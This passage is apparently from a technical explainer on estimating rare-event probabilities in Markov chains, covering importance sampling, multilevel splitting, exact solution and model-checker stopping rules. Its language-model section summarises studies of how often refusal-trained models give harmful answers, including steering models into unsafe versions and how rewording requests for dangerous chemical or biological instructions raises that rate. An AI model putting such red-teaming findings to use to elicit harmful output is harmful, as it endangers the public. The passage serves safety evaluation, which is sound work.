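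An approximate answer can still help in designing the alteration. *Policy Validation* solves a coarse, discrete version of the aircraft problem and uses the resulting collision probabilities to choose dangerous starting positions more often. Importance sampling then produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from direct sampling, and its estimate was close to the final value within 10,000 runs. The paper alters only the starting positions, and altering the later movements as well would have produced even more collisions. The weights correct for errors in the coarse solution unless it gives a dangerous start a collision probability of zero, because the altered simulation would then never choose that start.

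### A confident estimate that is too low

For the poor alteration in the table, the engineer makes both steps of the shortest route to an accident almost certain. This looks sensible, but there is an 82% chance that all 100 runs take exactly this route. Each run then has the same weight, (0.01/0.999)², so the estimate is 1 in 9,980 with a standard error of 0, although the true probability is 11 times higher.

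The missing probability comes from longer routes, because the real machine usually works for several steps before a fault appears. Importance sampling is still unbiased because a longer route, when it does occur, gets a very large weight: each extra step in "working" multiplies the weight by 0.89/0.001, or 890. Most experiments therefore give estimates that are far too low, and a few give estimates that are far too high. The variance is infinite, so the square-root law does not apply and the standard error calculated from the runs is meaningless.

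The engineer can't detect this from the weights alone, because the perfect alteration also produces identical weights. Repeating the estimate with a different alteration helps, or comparing it with a more common failure whose probability plain simulation can measure.

Another precaution is to simulate a tenth of the runs with the real probabilities and calculate all weights relative to the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, and the method never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain simulation. However, 100 runs of the poor alteration would still usually give an estimate that is much too low.

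### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not change the transition probabilities. It divides the path to failure into stages and starts many new runs from the states where earlier runs completed a stage. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the system completed the earlier ones.

Suppose that a failure requires three stages, each with probability 0.1, so that its probability is 0.001. The engineer simulates the first stage n times and stores the states of the runs that complete it. The engineer then starts n trials of the second stage from these states, and does the same for the third. Each observed fraction has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. If the fractions are independent, the relative variance of their product is approximately the sum of theirs, 27/n. Estimating the failure probability to within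 ±10% at 95% confidence requires an n of about 10,400, or about 31,100 trials in total.

Plain simulation would take about 384,000 full runs to reach the same accuracy. Most of these runs end during the first stage, so the average run contains 1.11 stage trials. In total, plain simulation would need about 14 times as many stage trials as splitting.

Splitting reduces the computation much more for rarer failures. For example, if a failure with probability one in a billion consists of nine stages, each with probability 0.1, splitting would need about 280,000 trials, whereas plain simulation would need 384 billion runs.

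These numbers hold only if the engineer can find stages of suitable probability. The four-state machine has only one natural intermediate state, "degraded". It reaches this state with probability 1/11 and then has an accident with probability 11/911. With the best division of trials between the two stages, an accuracy of ±10% takes about 57,000 trials, about a sixth of the 350,000 full runs. Accidents are still rare in the last stage because the machine jumps from "degraded" to "accident" in one step, with no state in between from which to start new runs.

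The calculation also assumes that the starting states of each stage are representative. The machine always starts its second stage in the same state, but a car can enter a dangerous situation at many speeds and distances. If only five runs complete a stage, thousands of copies of those five may miss the situations that cause most accidents. The estimate can then be too low, as it can after a poor alteration in importance sampling. Engineers can also estimate the stage probabilities from recorded ordinary runs instead of starting new ones.

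### What the simulator must allow

Importance sampling requires the engineer to change the probabilities of random events inside the simulator and to calculate how probable everything that happened was, both with the real probabilities and with the altered ones. A simulator that only returns the next traffic scene does not allow this.

To use splitting, the engineer must be able to save the complete state of the simulation, including any memory inside the policy, and continue from it several times with new random numbers. The engineer also needs a measure of progress towards failure, such as the distance to the nearest car, but does not need any probabilities. If only the starting conditions are random, all copies of a run will continue identically, so the engineer has to vary the starting conditions of each copy instead. Neither method is possible on a real road, because nobody can restart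 the traffic from a dangerous moment.

### Language models as policies

These methods have a new use in language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete response is one run. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token, so someone with access to the model knows the transition probabilities exactly. However, there are far too many possible texts to write down the whole chain.

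Rare outputs matter when a model has many users. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages per day. At that rate, an output that occurs once in a million responses would occur thousands of times a day.

### Random inputs to a small model

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random token sequences to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. Each model always chose its most probable token, so only the input was random. They used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters and Spanish text, and 256 target tokens for each. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one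 in 100,000 and one in a billion, by taking 4.3 billion plain samples per kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,500 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One treated each input position separately and sampled tokens more often if they raised the target token's score. The other used a random walk through possible inputs, which can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, presumably because the larger models depend more on such combinations.

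Another method can estimate the probability of a target token without finding any input that produces it. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes just before choosing a token, for n random inputs. It then splits each set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. This produces n² artificial examples, enough to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion within the permitted budget. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, but the splitting procedure only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

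Both forms of importance sampling did better than this extrapolation, and all three did better than plain sampling. However, before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They did this partly because their error measure is undefined for estimates of exactly zero. In practice, nobody would have the true probabilities needed for this fit.

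*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark without this adjustment, using an error measure that also works for zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

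They also introduced a form of multilevel splitting that works on the activations. The algorithm draws a population of activations from a fitted probability distribution and ranks them by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. It discards the lowest-ranked activations, copies the rest and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the current level. It repeats these steps until the target token has the highest score. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each level.

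When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer overestimates, but a method that always overestimates may also hide real differences between models.

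Splitting depends here on the fitted distribution, which treats the activations as independent after a rescaling. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The algorithm may also find activations that no actual text can produce. The reference values are themselves imprecise for the rarest outputs. A probability of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. All of the results come from tiny models, with random tokens as input and a single token as output.

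### Rare answers to one prompt

For a deployed model, it is more natural to fix the prompt and measure how often a random response is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did this by plain sampling. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

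Another language model judged the responses, and its mistakes matter more as the event gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a model that never did anything harmful would still appear to fail at least once on about 63% of requests when 10,000 responses were sampled for each. Neither sampling more responses nor using importance sampling would remove this error.

To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues created an unsafe version of each model. They calculated the average difference between the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added it to the activations as the model generated text. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In some variants of the method, the original model took over after the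 first few tokens, so the remaining tokens had a ratio of 1, which kept the weights from varying too much.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response, so it is weak evidence of accuracy at much smaller probabilities. One estimate, for a model called Phi-4, was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check with any realistic number of plain samples. One would also expect an estimate this low if the unsafe version rarely produced the harmful responses typical of the original.

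One safeguard is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so that the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. Mixing also caps the weights, but only weakly, because the cap multiplies from token to token. With equal parts of each model, it doubles with every token and exceeds 1,000 after ten.

Liu and colleagues use a kind of splitting called weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. Suppose the original model writes 100 partial responses, each with weight 0.01. At certain points the algorithm groups them by how likely they seem to become harmful. If two look dangerous and 98 do not, it can continue 50 copies drawn from the dangerous pair, each with weight 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the others, each with weight 0.0196. The total weight of each group stays the same. At the end, the estimate is the sum of the weights of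 the harmful responses.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the responses. They use the model's internal activations as the warning sign and report better efficiency than plain sampling on small and large models. Bad grouping can still make the estimate useless in practice. If the harmful responses develop from text that looked safe, most experiments will miss them, and the occasional one that finds them will give them a large weight. Splitting also needs an early sign of danger, so it would save little if a response turned harmful at a single improbable token, much like the machine's jump from "degraded" to "accident".

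One advantage over importance sampling with a specially designed model is that the engineer can reuse the same responses for a different definition of harm by judging them again and adding up the weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also covers what the rare responses look like and how researchers might control them. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of stories from a small model rather than safety failures.

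### From a few prompts to a whole deployment

An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another, even when both make the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

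Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a small test to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate the probability p of the behaviour for each test prompt and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, the highest scores often increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

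The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor again gives a probability of about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

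They tested this on versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

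Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can calculate it without sampling. A response that gave the same instructions in different words did not count. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would exceed a probability of one half. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to obtain the probabilities for such tests with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later used it.

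The extrapolation assumes that the ten worst test prompts show the pattern of the extreme tail and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues could check forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, while a large deployment may be a million times its size. Angell and colleagues also obtained good forecasts for unseen prompts, but they had randomly split a single collection of reworded requests, so the two parts were alike. Real attackers change their prompts when they learn what works, so the worst test prompts may no longer indicate what the worst deployment prompts are like.

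## Solving the chain exactly

An engineer who knows the machine's transition probabilities can calculate the probability of an accident without simulating the machine. Solving two linear equations gives exactly 1/911, which would take about 350,000 simulation runs to estimate to within 10%. A larger chain has more equations, which a computer solves either by elimination, as in school algebra, or by repeated approximation. Both methods usually take far less computation than simulation at the same accuracy, but widely used programs have returned wrong answers because they stopped approximating too soon.

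### Two equations for the machine

Let w be the probability of an accident from "working" and d the probability from "degraded". Each is an average over the possible next states, where "accident" counts as 1 and "finished" as 0:

w = 0.89w + 0.01d

d = 0.90w + 0.09d + 0.01

The first equation simplifies to 0.11w = 0.01d, so d = 11w. Substituting this into the second gives 10.01w = 0.90w + 0.01, so w = 1/911 and d = 11/911. A fault therefore raises the probability of an accident 11-fold, to about 1 in 83.

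The same method gives the mean number of steps, except that each step in an active state now adds 1. The equations are m = 1 + 0.89m + 0.01k from "working" and k = 1 + 0.90m + 0.09k from "degraded". Solving them gives m = 9200/911, or about 10.1 steps, and k = 10100/911, or about 11.1.

### The fundamental matrix

Both pairs of equations have the same coefficients and differ only in the constants, so one calculation can serve for both. Let Q be the part of the transition matrix that covers moves between active states. For the machine, its rows are (0.89, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.09). The Bellman equation V = R + QV then has the solution

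V = (I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ is called the fundamental matrix. It equals the infinite sum I + Q + Q² + …, and the entries of Qᵏ are the probabilities of being in each active state after k steps. Each entry of N is therefore the expected number of steps that a run spends in one state when it starts in another:

| Start | Steps in working | Steps in degraded |
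|---|---|---|
| Working | 9.989 | 0.110 |
| Degraded | 9.879 | 1.207 |

The first row adds up to the mean run length of 10.1 steps. A run from "working" spends an average of 0.110 steps in "degraded", and each of those steps leads to an accident with probability 0.01, so the probability of an accident is 0.0011, or 1/911.

The matrix also gives the variance of the run length. If t is the list of mean run lengths from each state, the variances are

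(2N − I)t − t²,

with each entry of t squared separately. From "working" this is about 92, and its square root is the standard deviation of 9.6 steps. An engineer can therefore work out how many runs a simulation would need without doing any.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) credits the fundamental matrix to Kemeny and Snell and its use in software reliability to Cheung. The paper applies the matrix to language model agents, which plan, call tools and eventually succeed or fail. In its Markov chain, the intermediate stages are the active states, and success and failure are the two final states.

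### Elimination

Elimination removes one unknown at a time. In the chain, this means removing a state and rerouting the paths through it. With "degraded" removed, the machine stays in "working" with probability 0.89989, finishes with probability 0.10 and has an accident with probability 0.00011. Dividing the accident probability by the sum of the finish and accident probabilities gives 1/911 again.

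Elimination takes about n³ operations for n states. With 1,000 states that is about a billion, which a computer does in a second or so. With a million states it is about 10¹⁸, which would take months at 100 billion operations per second, and the full table of transition probabilities would fill 8 terabytes. Most chains allow only a few moves from each state, so a program can store only the nonzero entries. But elimination tends to create new nonzero entries as it reroutes paths, which undoes part of the saving.

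Some states can be removed with little computation before the main calculation. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, replace certain sequences of moves with a single move when this cannot change the answer. They then pass the smaller chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a Markov model has a stated property. The whole calculation was up to 18 times faster than with Storm alone. The method often helped most with complicated properties, so the gain is likely to be smaller for a plain accident probability.

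### Iteration

Iteration starts with a guess, usually 0 for every active state, and puts it into the right-hand side of the equations. The result is a better guess, which goes into the right-hand side again. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep. For the machine, the first three sweeps give w = 0, 0.0001 and 0.000198.

These intermediate results are useful because, as Homma and Brunskill explain, the k-th sweep gives the exact value of following the policy for k steps. After 20 sweeps w is 0.00094, so the machine has a 0.094% chance of an accident in its first 20 steps, which is 86% of its total accident probability.

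According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a sweep over n states takes at most about n² operations, and fewer if many moves are impossible. A chain with a million states and ten possible moves from each needs only 10 million multiplications per sweep. The total depends on the number of sweeps needed.

With a discount factor γ, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Each additional correct digit takes ln 10 / ln(1/γ) sweeps, which is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. For γ close to 1, this is roughly 2.3/(1 − γ) sweeps, so iteration is slow when the horizon is long. For the harder task of finding the best policy, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a worst case that grows slightly faster, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)).

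Without a discount, the largest eigenvalue of Q takes the place of γ. It is the factor by which the probability that a run is still going eventually shrinks with each step. For the machine it is about 0.901, so another digit again takes about 22 sweeps. Simulation needs 100 times as many runs for each further digit, and the difference soon becomes enormous:

| Relative error of the accident probability | Sweeps | Simulated runs (95% confidence) |
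|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | about 350,000 |
| 1% | 46 | about 35 million |
| 0.1% | 68 | about 3.5 billion |
| 0.0001% | 134 | about 3.5 quadrillion |

Each sweep of this small chain takes four multiplications. A simulator doing a million runs per second would take about 110 years to estimate the last row.

The accident's rarity hardly affects the number of sweeps iteration needs. If the accident step had a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.01, simulation would need about 1,000 times as many runs for the same relative error, while iteration would still need 24 sweeps to get within 10%. The engineer has to set the precision relative to the answer, because an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ is useless for a probability of 10⁻⁹. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that safety analysis can still take a lot of computation when probabilities are very low or a system has many components.

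Programs can speed up iteration by using each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next sweep. This usually works best when the program starts with the states closest to the end of a run. In tests of this method, a random order of states made the calculation two to eight times slower. Programs can also divide the chain into groups of states that can all reach one another and solve the last group first, so that the earlier groups can use its finished values.

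### Stopping too soon

The table gives the number of sweeps needed, but an engineer who does not know the answer cannot measure the remaining error. The usual rule, which Homma and Brunskill also give, is to stop when no value changes by more than a small number such as 10⁻⁶. But a small change can mean either that the answer is nearly right or that it is improving slowly.

For example, a system might have one active state, where it stays at each step with probability 0.999999. Otherwise, it is equally likely to have an accident or reach safety, so its accident probability is 0.5. If the program's initial estimate is 0, the first sweep raises it to 0.0000005. This change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports an accident probability of almost zero.

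The error left after a sweep is at most the largest change in that sweep multiplied by the mean number of steps remaining after the next step. In this system that number is 999,999, so a change of 0.0000005 gives a bound of almost exactly 0.5. For the machine the number is about 10, so stopping at a change of 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of up to about 10⁻⁵, or nearly 1% of the accident probability.

Discounting gives a similar limit for any chain. The error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so an engineer who wants an error below 10⁻⁶ can stop when the change falls below 10⁻⁸. Accident probabilities are not discounted, so no such general factor exists for them.

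Iteration that starts from 0 approaches an accident probability from below, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is.

Ignoring the steps on which nothing happens fixes the example, giving 0.5 immediately, but the same problem arises when a system keeps moving between several states without getting closer to an end. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, used a small model of this kind to test Storm and PRISM, another probabilistic model checker. The correct answer was 0.75, but with the precision set to 10⁻⁶ both programs returned 0.7248. Setting it to 10⁻⁸ improved the result to 0.7497, still without any guarantee of accuracy.

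According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody had a reliable stopping rule for reachability probabilities until a few years earlier, and all model checkers used a best-effort rule instead.

### Bounds from both sides

The remedy is to approach the answer from above as well. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2018) describes a method that keeps two values for each state. The lower starts at 0 and the upper at 1, and every sweep updates both with the same equations. The true probability always lies between them, so once they are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint has an error below ε.

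The program must first find every state from which an accident is impossible and set its value to 0. In the machine, "finished" leads only to itself, so any value satisfies its equation. If its upper bound started at 1, it would stay there and keep the upper bounds of the other states too high. The program can find such states by searching through the possible moves, without calculating any probabilities.

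The guarantee requires more computation, because interval iteration updates two sets of values in each sweep and needs more sweeps. For the machine, it takes about 100 sweeps to guarantee an error below 1%, although the lower values are that accurate after 46. In the slow system, the gap between the bounds shrinks by only a millionth of its size per sweep, so an error below 10⁻⁶ takes about 13 million sweeps. Quatmann and Katoen's small model took about 300,000 sweeps.

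Quatmann and Katoen found a way to get tighter bounds. After k sweeps, their method gives two probabilities for each active state s: the probability x(s) of an accident within k steps, and the probability y(s) that the run is still going. Let u be the highest accident probability of any active state. A run from the state with that probability either has an accident within k steps or continues from some state whose accident probability is at most u. Hence u ≤ x + yu, which gives u ≤ x/(1 − y). We don't know which state this is, so the method takes the largest x/(1 − y) over all active states as an upper bound on their accident probabilities, and the smallest as a lower bound.

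In the slow system, one sweep gives x = 0.0000005 and y = 0.999999. Because this system has only one active state, both bounds equal x/(1 − y), which is exactly 0.5. The method helps less with the machine, because its two states have very different accident probabilities. After two sweeps, x/(1 − y) is 0.0005 in "working" and 0.108 in "degraded". On 130 benchmark cases, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

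*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) instead iterates from below until the values seem to have settled, then raises them slightly and tests whether the raised values are upper bounds. If another sweep increases none of them, they are upper bounds. Otherwise, the program continues iterating with a stricter stopping rule, then raises and tests the values again. In the slow system, a candidate bound of 0.000001 would rise to about 0.0000015 in the test sweep, so the program would reject it.

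Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but mean run lengths and other expected rewards have no such natural upper limit. Interval iteration needs an upper limit to start from, which a program can calculate from limits on the expected number of visits to each state. Quatmann and Katoen's method works without a starting limit. Researchers have also extended the two-sided approach to more general models. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025), for example, covers games in which two players choose their actions at the same time.

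### Rounding and exact fractions

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation. If a chain is slow enough, the improvement from one sweep can be smaller than the rounding error, and then even a sound method stops making progress. Elimination is exact in theory but is also subject to rounding errors. A program can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to keep them valid, but this does not tighten them.

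Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. If all the transition probabilities are fractions, so is the answer. But the numbers in these fractions can be too large to handle easily. For a chain with 1,000 states and probabilities given to two decimal places, the answer's denominator can have about 2,000 digits.

Rational search combines fast iteration with an exact check. Ordinary iteration might give 0.00109769 and 0.0120746 for the machine. The program looks for simple fractions near these numbers, finds 1/911 and 11/911, and uses rational arithmetic to check whether they satisfy the equations exactly. If they do, they are the answer. Otherwise, the program iterates further and tries again. Haddad and Monmege also lowered the known bound on the number of iterations needed to guarantee that rounding to a fraction gives the exact value, but the bound is still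 far too large for most practical purposes.

### Comparisons of the tools

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough comparison. They tested the model checkers Storm and mcsta on 80 benchmark cases, with a 15-minute limit for each. They counted a result as wrong if its relative error was above 0.001, which is generous, since they set the stopping threshold to 10⁻⁶.

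| Method | Wrong results in Storm | Wrong results in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

The wrong results from the sound methods in mcsta seem to come at least partly from bugs in the step that simplifies the model before iteration. A proof that a method is correct does not cover the program that implements it, so an important result is worth checking with a second program. Rational search was always right but finished only 25 of the 80 cases, while optimistic and interval iteration in Storm each solved 77.

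Most of these cases also required the program to find the best policy. The results more relevant to evaluating a fixed policy come from a part of the study that used policy iteration, which solves the induced chain of one policy after another. Several fast equation solvers without an error guarantee led to between 3 and 10 wrong answers. Optimistic value iteration and elimination with ordinary rounding led to none.

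Elimination with exact fractions solved 27 cases, or 50 when the program divided the model into groups of states. It solved more cases than elimination with rounding, possibly because rounding errors made the search switch policies unnecessarily. This advantage would disappear for a fixed policy.

Hartmanns and colleagues also built a model that is difficult for every method. Its states form two arms of length n, and each step along an arm has a 50% chance of sending the system back to the start. With n = 20 the model has only 41 states, but a policy that always tries to move forward takes about 1.6 million steps on average to reach an end. Ordinary iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 for the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the good end, but the correct values are 1/3 and 2/3. For large enough n, every method without exact arithmetic failed.

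Such structures also occur in practice. A set of 200 models from a system that monitors risk during operation contains many moves back to the start, and ordinary iteration gave wrong results for many of the models. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic value iteration as a sensible default but found no method that was best on every model. For a fixed policy with at most a few thousand states, elimination is a good alternative, and an engineer can repeat it with exact fractions if the result matters enough.

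### What else the solution gives

Elimination gives the value of every state and also factors I − Q. A program can reuse the factors to answer each further question about the same chain, such as the mean run length or the expected cost of repairs, in only about n² operations.

The fundamental matrix also shows how strongly the answer depends on each transition probability. Suppose that a small probability δ moves from the transition s → a to the transition s → b. The value from the starting state then changes by approximately

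δ × N(start, s) × (V(b) − V(a)).

This is the size of the change, times the expected number of steps in s, times V(b) − V(a), taking V to be 1 in "accident". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* similarly represents a design change, such as giving an agent a fallback tool, by small changes to Q, without running the whole benchmark again.

For larger changes, it is safer to solve the equations again. Here are the results of doubling one probability of the machine at a time and reducing the probability of moving to "working" by the same amount:

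| Change | New accident probability |
|---|---|
| Working to degraded, 0.01 to 0.02 | 1 in 456 |
| Degraded to accident, 0.01 to 0.02 | 1 in 456 |
| Degraded to degraded, 0.09 to 0.18 | 1 in 821 |
| Working to finished, 0.10 to 0.20 | 1 in 1,821 |

Doubling either the probability of a fault or the probability of an accident while degraded nearly doubles the risk. The machine spends about ten steps in "working", where a fault raises the accident probability from 1/911 to 11/911. It spends only 0.11 steps in "degraded", where an accident raises that probability from 1/911 to 1. Multiplying the number of steps by the increase in probability gives the same result for both states, so reducing the number of faults helps as much as making each fault less dangerous. Finishing the task sooner also helps, because it leaves less time for faults.

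An exact solution is only as accurate as its inputs. In the same calculation, if the engineer knows only that the accident step has a probability between 0.005 and 0.02, the machine's accident probability can be anywhere from 1 in 1,821 to 1 in 456. Rational arithmetic would give both limits exactly but would not narrow the range. Simulation has the same weakness, since a simulator with a wrong transition probability converges to the same wrong answer. Only better information about the machine can narrow the range, for example from recorded runs, though estimates from those runs have errors of their own.

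## When the state space is too large

Exact analysis of a chain with a billion states means solving a billion equations, whereas the number of simulated runs needed does not depend on the number of states. Simulation should need less computation once a problem is large enough. In the 1950s, mathematicians calculated the problem size at which both methods need the same amount of computation, but they made assumptions that many real chains do not satisfy.

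### Solving equations with random walks

In 1950, Forsythe and Leibler published von Neumann and Ulam's idea for inverting a matrix using random walks. With a discount factor γ, the matrix to invert is I − γP, and its inverse is a discounted version of the fundamental matrix. Each simulated run starts in state i and, before each step, stops with probability 1 − γ. The fraction of runs that stop in state j, divided by 1 − γ, estimates the inverse's entry in row i, column j. For example, if γ is 0.9 and 30% of the runs stop in j, the estimate is 3.

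The estimated value of state i is the average of R(j)/(1 − γ) over the runs, where j is the state in which each run stopped. This estimate ignores the rewards in the earlier states of each run. In 1952, Wasow proposed using every state in the run instead. Barto and Duff showed in *Monte Carlo Matrix Inversion and Reinforcement Learning*, a 1993 conference paper, that his method, applied to a policy's own chain, averages discounted returns and is therefore the same as Monte Carlo evaluation.

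### The break-even size

In 1954, Curtiss compared the number of multiplications that random walks and iteration need to find one component of the solution, which here is the value of one state. For policy evaluation, Barto and Duff restate his formulas as follows:

simulation: (1/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 2/ξ²)

iteration: (1 + ln ξ/ln γ) × n² + n

Here n is the number of states, and ξ is the fraction to which the method must reduce the initial error. Simulation achieves this reduction with 95% confidence. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the mean number of states that a run visits, and 1 + 2/ξ² is roughly the number of runs. For iteration, n² is the number of multiplications per sweep, and 1 + ln ξ/ln γ is roughly the number of sweeps, since each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ.

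With γ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.01, simulation takes about 40,000 multiplications for a chain of any size. Iteration takes the same number for a chain of about 72 states, and more for larger chains. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.001, simulation takes 20 million multiplications, and iteration takes more than that once the chain has more than about 550 states.

The discount factor hardly affects the break-even size. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at ξ = 0.001 changes it from 550 to 540, because a longer horizon increases the computation for both methods by about the same factor. The required accuracy affects it far more, since simulation needs 100 times as many runs for each further digit.

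Barto and Duff concluded that reinforcement learning, which learns from sampled runs, may be more efficient than other known methods on sufficiently large problems, despite its reputation for being slow.

### Sparse chains and higher accuracy

The n² in the formula for iteration assumes that the chain can move from every state to every other state. With only ten possible moves from each state, a sweep takes 10n multiplications, and the break-even size is much larger. For γ = 0.9, the formulas give these numbers of states:

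| Remaining error ξ | All moves possible | Ten moves per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 67 | about 450 |
| 0.001 | about 550 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 4,800 | about 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | about 390,000 | about 15 billion |

For a chain with a million states and ten moves per state, simulation is therefore the better choice at ξ = 0.001, and iteration is better at ξ = 0.0001. Both computations are small by modern standards, and storing the chain is often a bigger problem than solving it. Iteration at ξ = 0.0001 takes under a billion multiplications, which is about a second of computation.

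### One state or all of them

Curtiss's comparison is for the value of a single state. Iteration gives the values of all states with no extra computation, while running separate simulations for each state multiplies the computation by n. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.001, if all moves are possible, simulation then takes fewer multiplications only above about 300,000 states, rather than 550. With ten possible moves per state, simulation takes about 30,000 times as many multiplications as iteration whatever the number of states, because both counts grow in proportion to n.

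Barto and Duff acknowledge this problem and mention a partial remedy, which is to use the same run to estimate the values of several states. This helps only with states that the runs visit. An engineer needs the values of other states to find out which situations are dangerous, but not to estimate the overall accident probability from a fixed starting state.

### Rare accidents

The formulas measure the remaining error as a fraction of the initial error. For an accident probability, the initial error can be almost 1, so ξ = 0.01 allows a remaining error of almost 0.01, which is far too large for the machine.

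For a fairer comparison, consider a large chain with ten moves per state that otherwise behaves like the machine. Its runs take ten steps on average, and iteration needs 24 sweeps to get within 10% of the accident probability. Counting a simulated step as one multiplication, the break-even sizes are:

| Accident probability | Break-even number of states |
|---|---|
| 1 in 911 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 16 million |
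| 1 in 1 billion | about 16 billion |

The rarer the accident, the larger the chain has to be before plain simulation takes less computation than exact analysis. Importance sampling can greatly lower this threshold if the engineer finds a good way to alter the transition probabilities, and splitting can do so if the engineer finds suitable stages on the way to the accident.

### A test of random-walk inversion

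*Monte Carlo Matrix Inversion Policy Evaluation* (Lu and Schuurmans, 2003) turned the 1950 method into an algorithm for policy evaluation. The algorithm treats every step of a run as the start of a new run, so one run contributes to the estimate for every state it visits. The paper compares it with two other ways of using sampled runs. One estimates the transition probabilities and solves the resulting chain. The other, temporal difference learning, adjusts a state's estimated value after each step, using the reward and the estimate for the next state.

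On randomly generated chains with 300 states and γ = 0.8, the random-walk method was about as accurate as solving the learned chain and much more accurate than temporal difference learning. With 20,000 sampled steps, the random-walk method's running time grew in proportion to the number of states, because it estimated the value of every state. Solving the learned chain was often the quickest method on small chains, but its running time grew much faster on large ones.

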